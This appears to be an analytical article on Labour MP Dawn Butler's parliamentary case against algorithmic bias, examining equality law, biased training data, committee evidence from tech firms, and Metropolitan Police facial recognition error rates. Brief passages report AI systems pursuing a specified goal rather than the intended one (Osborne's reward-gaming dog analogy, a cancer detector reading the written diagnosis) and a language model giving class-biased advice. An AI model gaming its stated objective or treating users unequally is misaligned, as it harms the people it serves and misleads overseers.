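# Dawn Butler on algorithmic bias and race and gender discrimination by AI systems

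## Dawn Butler's record on AI and the argument she makes

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's tendency to give worse results to some groups than to others. A recruitment program may score women below equally able men, or a face-matching program may confuse black women with one another more often than it does white men. This bias often comes from the training data, the examples an AI system learns from. Dawn Butler, the Labour MP for Brent East in north-west London, has been raising the subject in the British Parliament since at least 2023. She calls the danger "automating discrimination", meaning that organisations build existing unequal treatment into computer systems and people then accept the results without question.

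Butler started out as a computer programmer and systems analyst, according to ICAEW's *Black History Month summit speaker* (2020). She was then an officer of the GMB trade union and an adviser to the Mayor of London before entering the House of Commons in 2005. She was out of Parliament between 2010 and 2015. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Dawn Butler*, she was a junior minister in the Cabinet Office from October 2009 to May 2010, Labour's shadow secretary of state for women and equalities from August 2017 to April 2020, and a member of the Commons science and technology committee from May 2020. She sits on the Speaker's Steering Group on AI, according to London Tech Week's *Dawn Butler*.

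The committee is a cross-party group of backbenchers who question witnesses and report to the House. Its inquiry into the governance of AI ran from October 2022 to May 2024 and let Butler question technology companies and the police about bias. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the committee, told the Commons that she had been "clear and persistent" in asking whether training datasets embed bias, according to the debate record reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament.

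Her main statements and appearances on AI since then are these:

- January and February 2023: Butler sat on the panel when the inquiry took its first evidence on 25 January, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), and again on 22 February, when the Science and Technology Committee heard from Google, BT and Microsoft.
- 29 June 2023: In a Commons debate on AI she made her fullest speech on the subject. "If we do not take this seriously, we will be automating discrimination," she said, according to Hansard (2023), the official record.
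- Second half of 2024: She wrote PoliticsHome's *We must address AI’s potential for bias* for The House, a magazine about Parliament. The danger had now become "automating and accelerating discrimination".
- 13 November 2024: She spoke in what Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition* described as the first such debate. Live facial recognition uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.
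- 23 October 2025: During a debate on Black History Month she asked a minister to make sure that AI in health care did not "automate bias and discrimination". The minister, Taiwo Owatemi, agreed that the government must look at AI's effect on health inequalities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Black History Month* (2025).
- 10 December 2025: She chaired a debate on AI safety, a role in which an MP keeps order and does not argue a case.
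- January 2026: Butler, in *As AI develops at an eye-watering pace and abuse increases*, responded to sexualised images that users had made with Grok, the AI tool on the platform X, and called for a digital bill of rights.
- 10 November 2026: Butler (2026), in *It’s Time the Law Caught Up With AI*, promoted her own bill on AI likenesses and restated the older argument about discrimination alongside it.

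### The argument, step by step

Butler makes the argument in pieces, spread over the 2023 speech, the facial recognition debate and the articles of 2024 and 2026. In order, the pieces run:

1. Employers, police officers, doctors and officials have treated some groups worse than others.
2. The records of their decisions preserve that unequal treatment.
3. Developers train AI systems on the records, and the systems reproduce the pattern.
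4. People defer to the output.
5. Those who were already marginalised lose more.
6. The harm becomes harder to see, to challenge and to correct.

Most of this argument can be tested against evidence. To support the first step, Butler told MPs in November 2024 that black men are eight times more likely than white men to be stopped and searched, and 35 times more likely under section 60, which lets police search people in a designated area without individual suspicion. She named no source for the figures. She then said that facial recognition "accelerates the discrimination that is already in the system", according to Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024).

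Clark gave the plainest illustration of the second and third steps in the June 2023 debate. He said that if recruitment data reflects the sex or ethnic background of previous staff, past biases may heavily influence a system's profile of the "ideal" candidate. Butler's examples included body mass index, passport photographs and a program that picked out only men as potential chief executives.

In June 2023 Butler read MPs a letter on the dangers of AI that ChatGPT had written at the request of her colleague Bell Ribeiro-Addy. One sentence warned that a model trained on biased data will learn and replicate the bias. Butler took the letter as a sign that "even AI itself recognises that there are some issues with AI". Her 2024 article repeats that sentence almost word for word, as her most technical wording of the third step, along with most of the sentence after it, but doesn't mention the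 letter. This doesn't weaken the claim, but the letter isn't evidence for it either, because a chatbot can produce a warning about bias just because such warnings are common in its training text.

The third step is also less automatic than "will learn" implies. Patel notes in an article on automated decisions that developers can audit the training data, monitor what the model produces and apply fairness measures. A developer who does this well may stop the system from repeating the old pattern. Butler needs only the weaker claim that the pattern tends to recur when nobody checks for it, which is much easier to defend. In the Commons she made the stronger claim that "many, if not most" AI-powered systems have been shown to contain bias, but supporting that would require something like a survey of systems in use, and she cited none.

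Butler's argument relies heavily on the claim that people will defer to AI systems, which is also its least supported part. In 2023 she predicted that it would become "so easy just to accept what the system is telling us". Chris Philp, who spoke for the Conservatives in the facial recognition debate, replied that an alert merely gives an officer a reason to stop someone and check who they are. If he is right, a person can catch the system's mistakes before they cause harm, but only if that person takes the checking seriously. A Stoke-on-Trent MP who spoke after Butler in June 2023 described a case that went badly, in which the Dutch tax authorities used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. Its mistakes financially ruined innocent families, and when they challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

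The fifth step does not quite follow from the first four. Butler's words were "further marginalised", but a system that faithfully copies an old disparity leaves people as badly off as they were. For them to become worse off, the system must do more than copy. It might spread the disparity more widely, since one prejudiced manager can turn an applicant away from one firm, while the same software at fifty firms can turn that applicant away from all of them. Or it might exaggerate the pattern in its data. Butler allowed for this in 2026 when she wrote that AI can "reproduce or amplify" existing biases, but evidence that a system reproduces a bias does not establish that it amplifies it.

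Public Law Project's *House of Commons AI debate* (2023), a legal charity's briefing for the June debate, supports the sixth step of Butler's argument. It says that public authorities are using automated decisions in immigration, welfare benefits, policing and prisons "under the radar". People who don't know that software played a part in a decision can hardly dispute the software. Matt Warman, the Conservative former minister who opened the debate, answered Butler's example of the male chief executives by saying that AI, "when done well", helps people to identify discrimination and remove it. An investigator can run a program a thousand times on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which is impossible with a manager. Much of Butler's case therefore depends on who gets access to the system, since automation hides discrimination from people without access but may expose it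 to those who have it.

Two value judgements link the factual steps in Butler's argument. The first concerns the standard for judging facial recognition, and more data on error rates would not settle her disagreement with Philp about it. Philp defended the technology as far more accurate than ordinary stop and search, which implies that a system is acceptable if it does better than the practice it replaces. Butler judges it by whether it treats people fairly, so a system can improve on a poor practice and still fail her test.

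The other is her rule that "we should always err on the side of safety and ethics". She supported it with a forecast that companies will invest in AI whatever happens, so Parliament need not worry about progress and can focus on protection. If the forecast is right, caution will do little to slow progress. Warman disagreed and told the House that the greatest risk to progress in public services comes from not using AI. A hospital that delays a good diagnostic tool while it checks for bias also harms patients, possibly including those Butler wants to protect. She acknowledges the medical benefits of AI but has not said how much delay she would accept.

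### The sober driver

Butler told the Commons in June 2023, "I used to be a computer programmer, so I like tech." She compared the people in the AI debate to friends she used to go out partying with. One would get completely drunk, and another would sit in the corner and refuse to join in. Butler was the driver, who enjoyed the party but stayed sober to get everyone home.

By November 2024, Butler's party analogy included four people. One friend stays at home because they do not care, one comes along but moans about the music, and one is "completely drunk on it all". Butler likes the music and the food but stays sober. The added person helps distinguish indifference from reluctance. Someone who lets facial recognition happen because they think it will happen anyway is not a critic of it, but affects policy in much the same way as an enthusiast.

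The comparison implies conditional acceptance, because the driver still goes to the party. In the same debate, Butler asked for facial recognition to be regulated and suggested considering the EU's requirement of prior judicial authorisation, whereas Liberty, the civil liberties group, wants a complete ban. She would prohibit some uses of AI and put binding rules on the rest. In her 2023 speech she called for a law to "outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI", and in 2026 she wrote that her proposals were "not about stopping AI".

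The comparison is not much help in deciding which uses belong in which group. Almost everybody in the debate would claim to be the sober one, and sobriety is compatible with both Butler's position and the government's. Clark asked for "cool, analytical heads" that afternoon. Paul Scully, then technology minister, rejected Butler's charge that the government was letting AI "off the leash" and called its approach "proportionate", according to LBC's *AI risks automating discrimination if threat not taken seriously* (2023). He wanted existing regulators to apply broad principles in their own sectors, and argued that this flexibility would keep the rules up to date. Butler wanted new, legally binding regulations.

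### What equality law already covers

Both Conservative and Labour politicians have pointed to existing law. Warman said in 2023 that it is "already illegal to discriminate", whether or not a company uses AI in its personnel decisions. In January 2026 the Labour minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about progress on an AI bill and answered that "a range of existing rules already apply", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Butler told the Commons that she had at first accepted the idea of extending current legislation, but that the evidence given to her committee had changed her mind.

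The main statute, the Equality Act 2010, protects people against discrimination on nine grounds, called protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that disadvantages people who share a characteristic, when the person applying the rule cannot justify it.

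Suppose a firm uses software to shortlist job applicants. The developer trained the software on the firm's hires over the past ten years, most of them men with no gaps in their employment. If the software takes an applicant's sex as an input and lowers women's scores because of it, the firm is discriminating directly and, with narrow exceptions, has no defence.

Now suppose that the developer deletes sex from the data. The software still gives points for an unbroken work history, because the people hired in the past had one. Women more often take time out to care for children, so 40 men but 20 women reach the shortlist. The rule is the same for everyone, but a woman's chance of passing is half a man's. This is indirect discrimination unless the firm can show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It would need evidence that people with gaps in their work history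 do the job worse, and a reason why no less damaging test would work. The firm cannot get that evidence from the training data if the data records only whom managers hired, and not how well those people did the job.

All of this can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. The Act does not mention AI, but Patel reports, citing guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality regulator, that employers can still be liable for a tool's discriminatory results. Warman therefore had a good answer about what is lawful, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. She does not know that the software gave points for unbroken employment, and she has never seen the figures of 40 and 20 that would make her case.

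Public bodies must also consider, before anyone suffers harm, how their actions affect equality. Under this public sector equality duty, a council that bought the same shortlisting software would have to ask in advance whether it disadvantaged women. The Court of Appeal applied the duty to AI in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought over live facial recognition in South Wales. According to *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a presentation by a lawyer at the Commission (Ali-Adib, 2025), South Wales Police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The standard was no lower for a trial of the software, and a manufacturer's refusal to release information was no excuse, because a public body cannot hand the duty to its supplier.

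The duty has limits too, because it governs only how a public body makes a decision. The council could investigate properly, find the gap between men and women, buy the software anyway and still have met the duty, although a rejected applicant could then sue it for indirect discrimination.

Ali-Adib reports that British cases about AI are rare and suggests several reasons. Claimants may need data scientists to examine a system that its owner keeps closed, and they may face multinational companies that can prolong the proceedings until the claimant runs out of money. Employment tribunals do not award costs to successful parties, so even a winner may have to pay for the experts. Mr Manjang, a food delivery driver, did bring a claim, alleging that Uber Eats' facial recognition technology had discriminated against him because of his race. The Commission helped to fund his claim. Uber Eats settled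 without admitting liability, so there was no ruling on his allegation about the technology.

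## Biased data and the people who build AI systems

In the June 2023 Commons debate, Butler gave three examples of biased systems: body mass index, a program for finding chief executives, and the automatic check on passport photographs. She treated all three as problems of biased data, but they go wrong in different ways, so a fix for one may not help another.

### Body mass index

Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use it as a quick guide to whether someone's weight endangers their health. Butler told MPs that its inventor, an astronomer and mathematician, was looking for the statistically average man, and that nobody meant it for medicine. Her history is largely right. Adolphe Quetelet derived the formula from men's heights and weights in the 1830s, as her committee noted in its interim report, *The governance of artificial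 intelligence* (2023).

She added that BMI was "always discriminatory against women, Asian men and black people". Medical guidance supports part of this. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, sets the obesity threshold at a BMI of 30 for most adults, but at 27.5 for people of Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean family background, who tend to develop conditions such as type 2 diabetes at a lower BMI. A clinic that applied 30 to everybody would overlook some Asian and Black patients who are at risk. The guidance has no separate threshold for women.

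"Always" is too strong, because the unfairness comes from applying one threshold to everyone, and doctors can change a threshold. Butler also said that a high BMI can prevent people from having certain procedures. A lower threshold for Asian patients helps doctors spot those at risk of diabetes, but a hospital that used the same threshold to decide who may have surgery would turn more Asian patients away.

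Butler claimed that BMI would carry its bias "into anything that the AI produces", but that depends on what data the developer uses. If the medical records contain only the label "obese" or "not obese", based on the general threshold, a system cannot recover the information the label left out. A system given height, weight, ethnicity and later illnesses can learn that a BMI of 28 is more dangerous for some patients than for others.

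The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January records Butler asking Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare AI firm Jiva.ai, whether his program could remove biases that medicine already contains. "Not automatically," he said. It might be able to point out a bias, but a person would have to recognise it and decide what to do. He added that clinical trials had repeatedly exposed bias in the data behind new diagnostic tools. Butler therefore overstated things in June when she told the House that the committee had heard no evidence that anyone would rule out or mitigate a flawed measure such as BMI. Patel had described these two safeguards, although he had not shown that either worked for BMI.

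A month after Patel's evidence, Butler disagreed with Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, about when to correct the bias. Hall said that nobody could clean up the whole health system, and that people who waited for that would never start. "I find that problematic," Butler replied, because biased medicine already causes deaths. Hall is surely right about the NHS as a whole, but a developer planning to use BMI in a diagnostic tool can check that measure before any patient depends on it. This would address much of Butler's concern.

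### The chief executives and the passport photograph

Butler gave her second example when she intervened in Matt Warman's opening speech, asking if he knew of an AI system that looked for potential chief executives and "would identify only male CEOs because of the data that had been input". She did not name the system or its maker. Warman agreed that AI done badly "cements" discrimination into a system, according to Hansard.

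Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, had used the example of chief executives to explain the mechanism to her in January. He said that a person who notices how few women run companies may jump to the conclusion that women don't do that sort of thing. Intelligence lets people look closer and see that this is wrong, but a model that uses the simplest explanation may be unable even to represent the better one. Cohen was answering a question about policing, and he did not say that anyone had built such a recruitment tool.

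A system can pick only men even when its training data included some women. If 90 of the 100 chief executives in the data were men, a system that chose people in the same proportions would put one woman on a shortlist of ten. But most such systems give each candidate a score and take the highest. If being male adds even a little to the score, every man ranks above every equally qualified woman, and the shortlist may contain no women. A small bias and a cut-off can therefore turn a 90 per cent majority in the data into 100 per cent of the shortlist, which is the amplification that Butler's wider argument depends on.

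Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, told Butler that Amazon had admitted in 2018 that its hiring algorithm favoured men over women whose CVs were otherwise identical. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is therefore good evidence of what a model can learn from a company's records, but weaker evidence that the tool kept particular women from getting jobs. Cohen told the committee that developers can try to make a model ignore a characteristic such as sex, but that some of its influence tends to remain when the data measures that characteristic poorly.

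The passport example is a different kind of failure. Butler said the system keeps mistaking an applicant's disability for closed eyes. She did not say which disability, but a drooping eyelid could have this effect. Software trained on few photographs of people with drooping eyelids may learn to treat any half-covered eye as closed.

This can happen because disabled applicants are missing from the data, even if no official has treated them badly. Adding photographs of them should help. In a recruitment system, by contrast, adding records of another thirty years of mostly male chief executives would only strengthen the pattern.

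A developer can also easily miss the fault. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants have a drooping eyelid, and the software misreads all 20 and nobody else. The software is 99.8 per cent accurate overall but fails for everyone with a drooping eyelid, and only a separate test on that group would reveal the problem. The harm depends on what the applicant can do next. If an official can look at the photograph and accept it, the mistake delays the application by a few minutes or days, but an applicant with no way past the software cannot get a passport.

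### "Rubbish in, rubbish out"

Later in the June debate Robin Millar, the Conservative MP for Aberconwy, suggested that bias "does not actually exist within the system unless it is intentionally programmed". He said the computer is "just processing" and people apply the idea of prejudice to its output. Butler told him he was "absolutely right", because AI generates its output from the data it receives, which she summed up as "rubbish in, rubbish out". Millar agreed.

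Butler and Millar contradicted each other, though politely. If biased data produces biased output, a system can be biased even though nobody programmed it to be. Millar was right that a computer has no understanding of prejudice, and this matters when deciding whom to blame, since the engineers who built a sexist hiring tool may not have intended it to be sexist. But a woman whose score falls because of her sex loses the interview whatever the engineers intended. The lower score also exists before anyone interprets it, and an investigator can measure it.

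Butler's slogan is incomplete too, as Osborne had pointed out to her in January. He said an AI system trained on perfect data could still do the wrong thing, because it pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want", so bias is not purely a matter of "garbage in, garbage out", as some people present it. He told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that pulled a child out of the Seine and was rewarded with a steak. The dog then started pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them.

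The same thing can happen in a hospital with accurate records. Suppose managers want to find the patients who most need extra care, and use a system to predict who will cost the most to treat. Patients who struggle to get appointments cost little, however ill they are, so the system puts them at the bottom of the list. Cleaning the data would not help, because the managers chose the wrong thing to predict.

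Labels can also cause errors. Manish Patel described an algorithm that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer on scans. When a company examined how it worked, it found that the algorithm was reading the diagnosis, which was already written in one corner of the image. Patel also warned that doctors' existing diagnostic methods have flaws, so a developer may not know whether the labels in the training data are correct.

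Butler said that the truth was "more complex" than her slogan, but her remedy was to "sort out the biases before we put in the data". Osborne's evidence suggests that nobody can do this completely. When she asked him in January whether all datasets are biased, he said yes, because somebody always decides what is worth measuring and how to divide the world into categories. Developers can still find out whether a particular bias affects a particular decision, but they have to test the finished system to do so.

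In November 2023, Butler heard about a test of this kind from Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for that month's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford described how researchers at the government's new AI Safety Institute had changed the hints they gave a language model about a user's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested that the user was working class.

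Clifford didn't name the model or say how large the difference was, and Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations. Developers have replaced the models of 2023 several times, so the demonstration is better evidence that such a bias can arise than of how today's chatbots behave. It also shows a gap in the Equality Act, which doesn't include class among its nine protected characteristics. A careers service whose chatbot steered working-class teenagers towards lower-paid jobs would not break the Act by treating them differently because of their class.

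### What Google, BT and Microsoft told her

The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Butler questioned three companies on 22 February 2023 about what they did to reduce such risks. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, described a set of principles and a steering group of lawyers and engineers. Butler asked, "How do you not get comfortable with that?" Joseph said that BT also used software, overseen by people, to check continuously for bias in the data and for models whose behaviour had drifted.

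Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, gave the fullest account of a working procedure. Her team looked first for groups missing from the data, then for differences in how the model treated groups, and finally tested the nearly finished product with help from civil rights and human rights organisations. The last stage might well catch a fault like the one in the passport check. Butler asked whether people must accept that they can never remove all bias. Gennai thought it very hard to promise a fully fair product, but said products should always be fairer than they would have been without the tests.

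Hugh Milward of Microsoft set a lower standard, saying that AI cannot correct society's biases but should not amplify them. A hiring tool that copied an employer's old preference for men would meet that standard. Milward also compared bias to opinions of the BBC, which some people consider left-wing and others right-wing. The comparison suits a chatbot's politics but not a photograph checker that rejects one group of people more often than another, because anyone with the figures can count the rejections.

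Butler also asked how Parliament could legislate for enough care. Gennai described the "model cards" and "data cards" that Google publishes to tell people what a model is for and what went into it. She likened them to the nutrition label on a box of cereal. Butler suggested to Milward that social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and that this had not worked. He replied that the government should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. But rules on use apply to the employer or hospital using a system, which may know much less about the training data than the company that chose it.

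In June she complained to the Commons that when "we" ask certain organisations where their data comes from, the response is "very opaque". She had not put that question directly to the three companies in February. She also told MPs she understood that some firms scraped data from sites such as Reddit, which she did not consider a place to become informed. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, had partly supported this worry when he told the committee that half the input to PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media.

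Butler complained about secrecy at the Home Office when she intervened in a speech by Jo Gideon, the Conservative MP for Stoke-on-Trent Central. She cited *Biometric Britain*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. She said it covered how much the Home Office was paying companies, "but we do not know who they are". Without their names, the public could not find out how the companies gathered and used data. Gideon agreed that transparency was essential and said that the government's plans put no new duty on public bodies to be open about their use of AI.

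Knowing who supplies a system is a first step, but it does not show how the software works. The Metropolitan Police have said publicly that their facial recognition software comes from the Japanese company NEC. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, told the same debate that an official study had compared the software's outputs without any knowledge of the algorithm, which is NEC's property.

### Who builds the systems

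Butler asked the companies only one direct question about diversity, when she asked Milward whether Microsoft made sure that its advanced testers were diverse. Testers can report a fault but have no say in what the system is for. Milward had explained that Microsoft's staff try its products first and that members of the public can then sign up. He replied, "I actually don't know the answer to that," and the acting chair invited him to write to the committee.

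The argument about developers came from the witnesses. Joseph told the committee that bias can come from the data, the algorithms and the people who create them, and that bias from people is the hardest to deal with. He said only one in ten data scientists in the UK was a woman. At BT, women made up 30 per cent of the data scientists on its AI teams, and more than 25 per cent came from Black, Asian or minority ethnic groups. He believed a more diverse industry would have produced "many fewer" sexist and racist algorithms. Hall found the lack of diversity "really worrying". She was proudest of the scholarships that followed her 2017 review of AI for the government. They help people from other subjects, especially those from under-represented groups, take a master's degree in AI.

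Joseph gave figures on whom BT employed but did not compare the systems its teams built with those built by less diverse teams, so his claim about "many fewer" bad algorithms is an informed opinion. A researcher could test it by giving the same task to many teams of similar skill but different make-up, then measuring how the resulting systems treat each demographic group.

There is good reason to expect a team's diversity to have some effect, because a developer with a drooping eyelid would probably discover the passport fault the first time they tried the software on themselves. But no team can include people with every condition that might cause such a fault, and personal experience helps less when the bias doesn't show in any single case. A woman who loads the records of ninety male chief executives and ten female ones into a recruitment system gets the same model as a man would, unless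 she thinks to check the results. A diverse team may be more likely to think of this check, but Gennai's procedure requires it whoever is on the team.

### The committee's two reports

In June 2023, Clark praised Butler's persistence and listed bias first among the problems the government needed to address. Two months later the committee put it first among the "twelve challenges" in its interim report. The MPs wrote that AI "can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable". Their examples included recruitment tools that associate women's names with traditionally female jobs, and racial bias in insurance prices. They also recorded Manish Patel's view, from his exchange with Butler, that software could not automatically remove the bias in BMI. The chapter on bias described the problem but contained no remedy.

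The committee went much further in its final report, which it published in May 2024 under its newer name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It wrote that developers and users of AI "must not merely acknowledge" bias in their data but must act to reduce its effects. It wanted the government and regulators to require robust, independent testing before a system goes into use. It also wanted companies to summarise what they had done about bias in their training data and to publish statistics on the bias that remained in the results, much as large employers publish their gender pay gaps.

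Testing the results addresses the weakness in "rubbish in, rubbish out" because it can catch a badly chosen target as well as bad data. The comparison with pay is of limited help. What a pay gap measures is widely understood, but a report on a hiring tool could show either how often it selects women or how often it wrongly rejects them. The tool might do well on one figure and badly on the other, and the committee did not say which it wanted. Statistics by sex and race would also have missed the passport applicant's case.

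The MPs recommended that trained people should always review algorithmic decisions in areas such as recruitment and insurance, and that those affected should have a right to challenge them. But their summary warned that a human reviewer may not be an adequate check on a powerful and complex model. If so, human review gives rejected applicants little protection, and testing the model beforehand matters more.

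The committee addressed its recommendations to the party that would win the coming general election, which turned out to be Labour. In November 2025 the technology department received a written question about requiring AI developers to disclose biases they discover, as medicine makers must report problems. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his answer with the existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament.

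## Police facial recognition in London

Butler's examples of biased recruitment tools and passport checks are hard to test because outsiders have few figures for them. But the Metropolitan Police publish results for live facial recognition, and a government-funded laboratory has tested the software by race and sex. The police also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a database after the event. The two systems can use different software and fail in different ways, so evidence about one is often of little use in judging the other.

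### From watchlist to stop

On 24 May 2023, Lindsey Chiswick, then the Met's director of intelligence, described a live facial recognition deployment to Butler's committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Officers build a new watchlist for each operation, and a superintendent approves it. Most of the people on it are wanted by the courts or for particular crimes and may be in the area. At the time, the lists held about 8,000 or 9,000 images, though the one for the King's coronation held just over 10,000.

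Cameras on a van film people as they walk past. The software measures each face, compares it with every image on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. A score above the match threshold raises an alert, and a nearby officer receives both pictures on a phone. The officer can ignore the alert or talk to the person. The system immediately deletes faces that don't raise an alert, and the police delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

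### Butler questions the Met

Butler asked Chiswick whether 81 per cent of the people flagged by live facial recognition were innocent. "I don't recognise those figures," Chiswick replied. She said the system had raised two alerts at the coronation, both correct, and that the last six deployments had produced no false alerts.

Butler then described someone whom police had stopped near Oxford Circus in January 2022 because of a mistaken alert. She said the person showed identification but still had to undergo biometric tests. Chiswick did not have the details with her, but she stressed that officers make up their own minds about an alert. Butler replied, "But that is on paper."

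The six deployments had produced only four alerts in total. A system that was wrong in a third of its alerts would still get four in a row right about one time in five. Chiswick's figures were accurate, but the sample was too small to show that the system rarely made mistakes.

Butler also asked for a demographic breakdown of the watchlists. Chiswick said that the Met did not have one, because it chose people by the crimes they were wanted for and had no policing purpose for analysing the list by race or sex. She added that the Met would never compile a list that was 90 per cent any one group. Butler asked how it could know that if it did not measure it.

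She also asked why the Met had never used the cameras at a football match but had used them at the Notting Hill Carnival, which celebrates Caribbean culture. Chiswick said that the Met had used them at the carnival once, early on, and that the crowd had been too dense. A table published by the campaign group Big Brother Watch lists two carnivals, in 2016 and 2017. Location matters even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, because it can only misidentify people who walk past the cameras.

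### Where 81 and 86 per cent came from

The 81 per cent figure comes from Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The two University of Essex academics observed six trials that began in June 2018 and analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 matches as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. The technology had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped and correctly identified the other eight.

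Eight of the 42 matches, or 19 per cent, were confirmed as correct. The other 81 per cent includes 16 matches that officers had already rejected and four that nobody could check because police lost the people concerned. The press turned the 81 per cent into a claim about innocence, for example in Davies's (2019) report for ABC News, *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*. It would be more careful to say that 64 per cent of the people whom police stopped were not the people they wanted. That is still a poor result. The Met attacked the report when it came out, according to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

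The same trials are relevant to Butler's claim that people defer to machines. If all 16 of the officers' rejections were correct, they caught just over half of the software's 30 mistakes and acted on the other 14. The officers sometimes overruled the software, but their check on it was weak, and Fussey and Murray reported "a presumption to intervene".

In June 2023 Butler gave the Commons a figure of 86 per cent. It probably came from Big Brother Watch, whose work she cited in the same debate. The group counted 175 matches by the Met up to 16 May 2023, of which 150 were false, and that is 85.7 per cent. (It printed 84.7 per cent, which fits the 177 matches in its own table.)

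This total combines old and new deployments. The 2017 carnival alone accounts for 95 of the 150 false matches. The table shows 19 matches since January 2022, of which three (16 per cent) were false. Big Brother Watch suspects that the Met recorded some matches as correct without checking them, so the true share of false matches may be higher. Even so, the system Butler described had probably improved a good deal since the trials.

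### One deployment, two error rates

The Met usually gives the false positive rate, which is the number of mistaken alerts divided by the number of people scanned who are not on the watchlist. Butler's percentages are the share of alerts that are wrong. If cameras scan 60,000 people and raise 20 correct alerts and 10 mistaken ones, a third of the alerts are wrong, but the false positive rate is only about 1 in 6,000.

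The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. If the software raised only five correct alerts in the same crowd, the false positive rate would hardly change, but two thirds of the alerts would be wrong. According to Big Brother Watch, cameras at Oxford Circus in February 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one. The false positive rate was 0.08 per cent, but 87.5 per cent of the alerts were wrong.

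Both numbers are legitimate. A shopper who wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged needs the false positive rate, while an officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

### The National Physical Laboratory study

The figure of 1 in 6,000 comes from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which the National Physical Laboratory carried out for the Met and South Wales Police. The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, including police cadets, who walked past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. It then ran the recorded video through NEC's software again, using a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. This watchlist was far larger than a real one, to produce enough mistakes to study.

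The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at least once. The columns for sex and ethnicity count the same people.

| Match threshold | Recognition rate for people on the watchlist | Women | Men | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, with adjusted face detection | 89% | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
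| 0.58 | 88% | 7 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 16 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers and three of the 170 white ones. Mansfield found that the racial imbalance was statistically significant at the lower thresholds but not at 0.60 and above. He recommended that police use those higher thresholds where possible. Results were about the same for women and men at every threshold.

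The software can also fail to recognise someone on the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, with adjusted detection, it recognised 83 per cent of Black women and 90 per cent of everyone else. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

Butler has said that the Met's own report found bias. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, told a witness that the study had found "no significant evidence of bias". Neither mentioned that the study found significant bias at lower thresholds. Mansfield had told the committee that morning that the system "starts showing a bias" against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the Met had not been using them.

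Clark's version has a further weakness, because a study with very few mistakes to examine can easily find "no significant evidence" of bias even if the software is biased. At 0.60, with adjusted detection, the software wrongly matched only seven people. None of them was white, although white volunteers made up 45 per cent of the passes. If every pass had carried the same risk, the chance of this would have been about 1.5 per cent (0.55 multiplied by itself seven times). This does not prove bias, because the pattern was chosen for testing after the results were known. But the study does not show that the software treats everyone equally at 0.60 either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, added that the study was a snapshot of one version at one setting, and that the law did not clearly require the police to test at all.

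The study also gives a reason to take Butler's request for a watchlist breakdown seriously. Mansfield estimated false positive rates for two hypothetical watchlists based on arrest figures, one for London and one for South Wales. At a threshold of 0.58, Black women had the highest estimated rate with the London list, about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 5,800 for white men. With the smaller South Wales list, white men had the highest rate, about 1 in 32,000. These estimates are based on only a few faces, but they show that the make-up of a watchlist can change who gets flagged by mistake.

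Choosing people by their crimes does not remove this effect, because the groups may still be unevenly represented. Mansfield suggested that police might be able to test a watchlist for fairness before using it. The Met could run such a test and still delete the list the next day. The Met's public sector equality duty arguably gives it the purpose that Chiswick said was missing.

### The debate with Chris Philp

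Butler returned to the subject in the Westminster Hall debate of 13 November 2024, saying that live facial recognition overturns the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty, because a person whom "the machine" identifies has to prove their innocence. According to Parallel Parliament, Chris Philp answered that an alert only prompts an identity check and is not evidence for a conviction.

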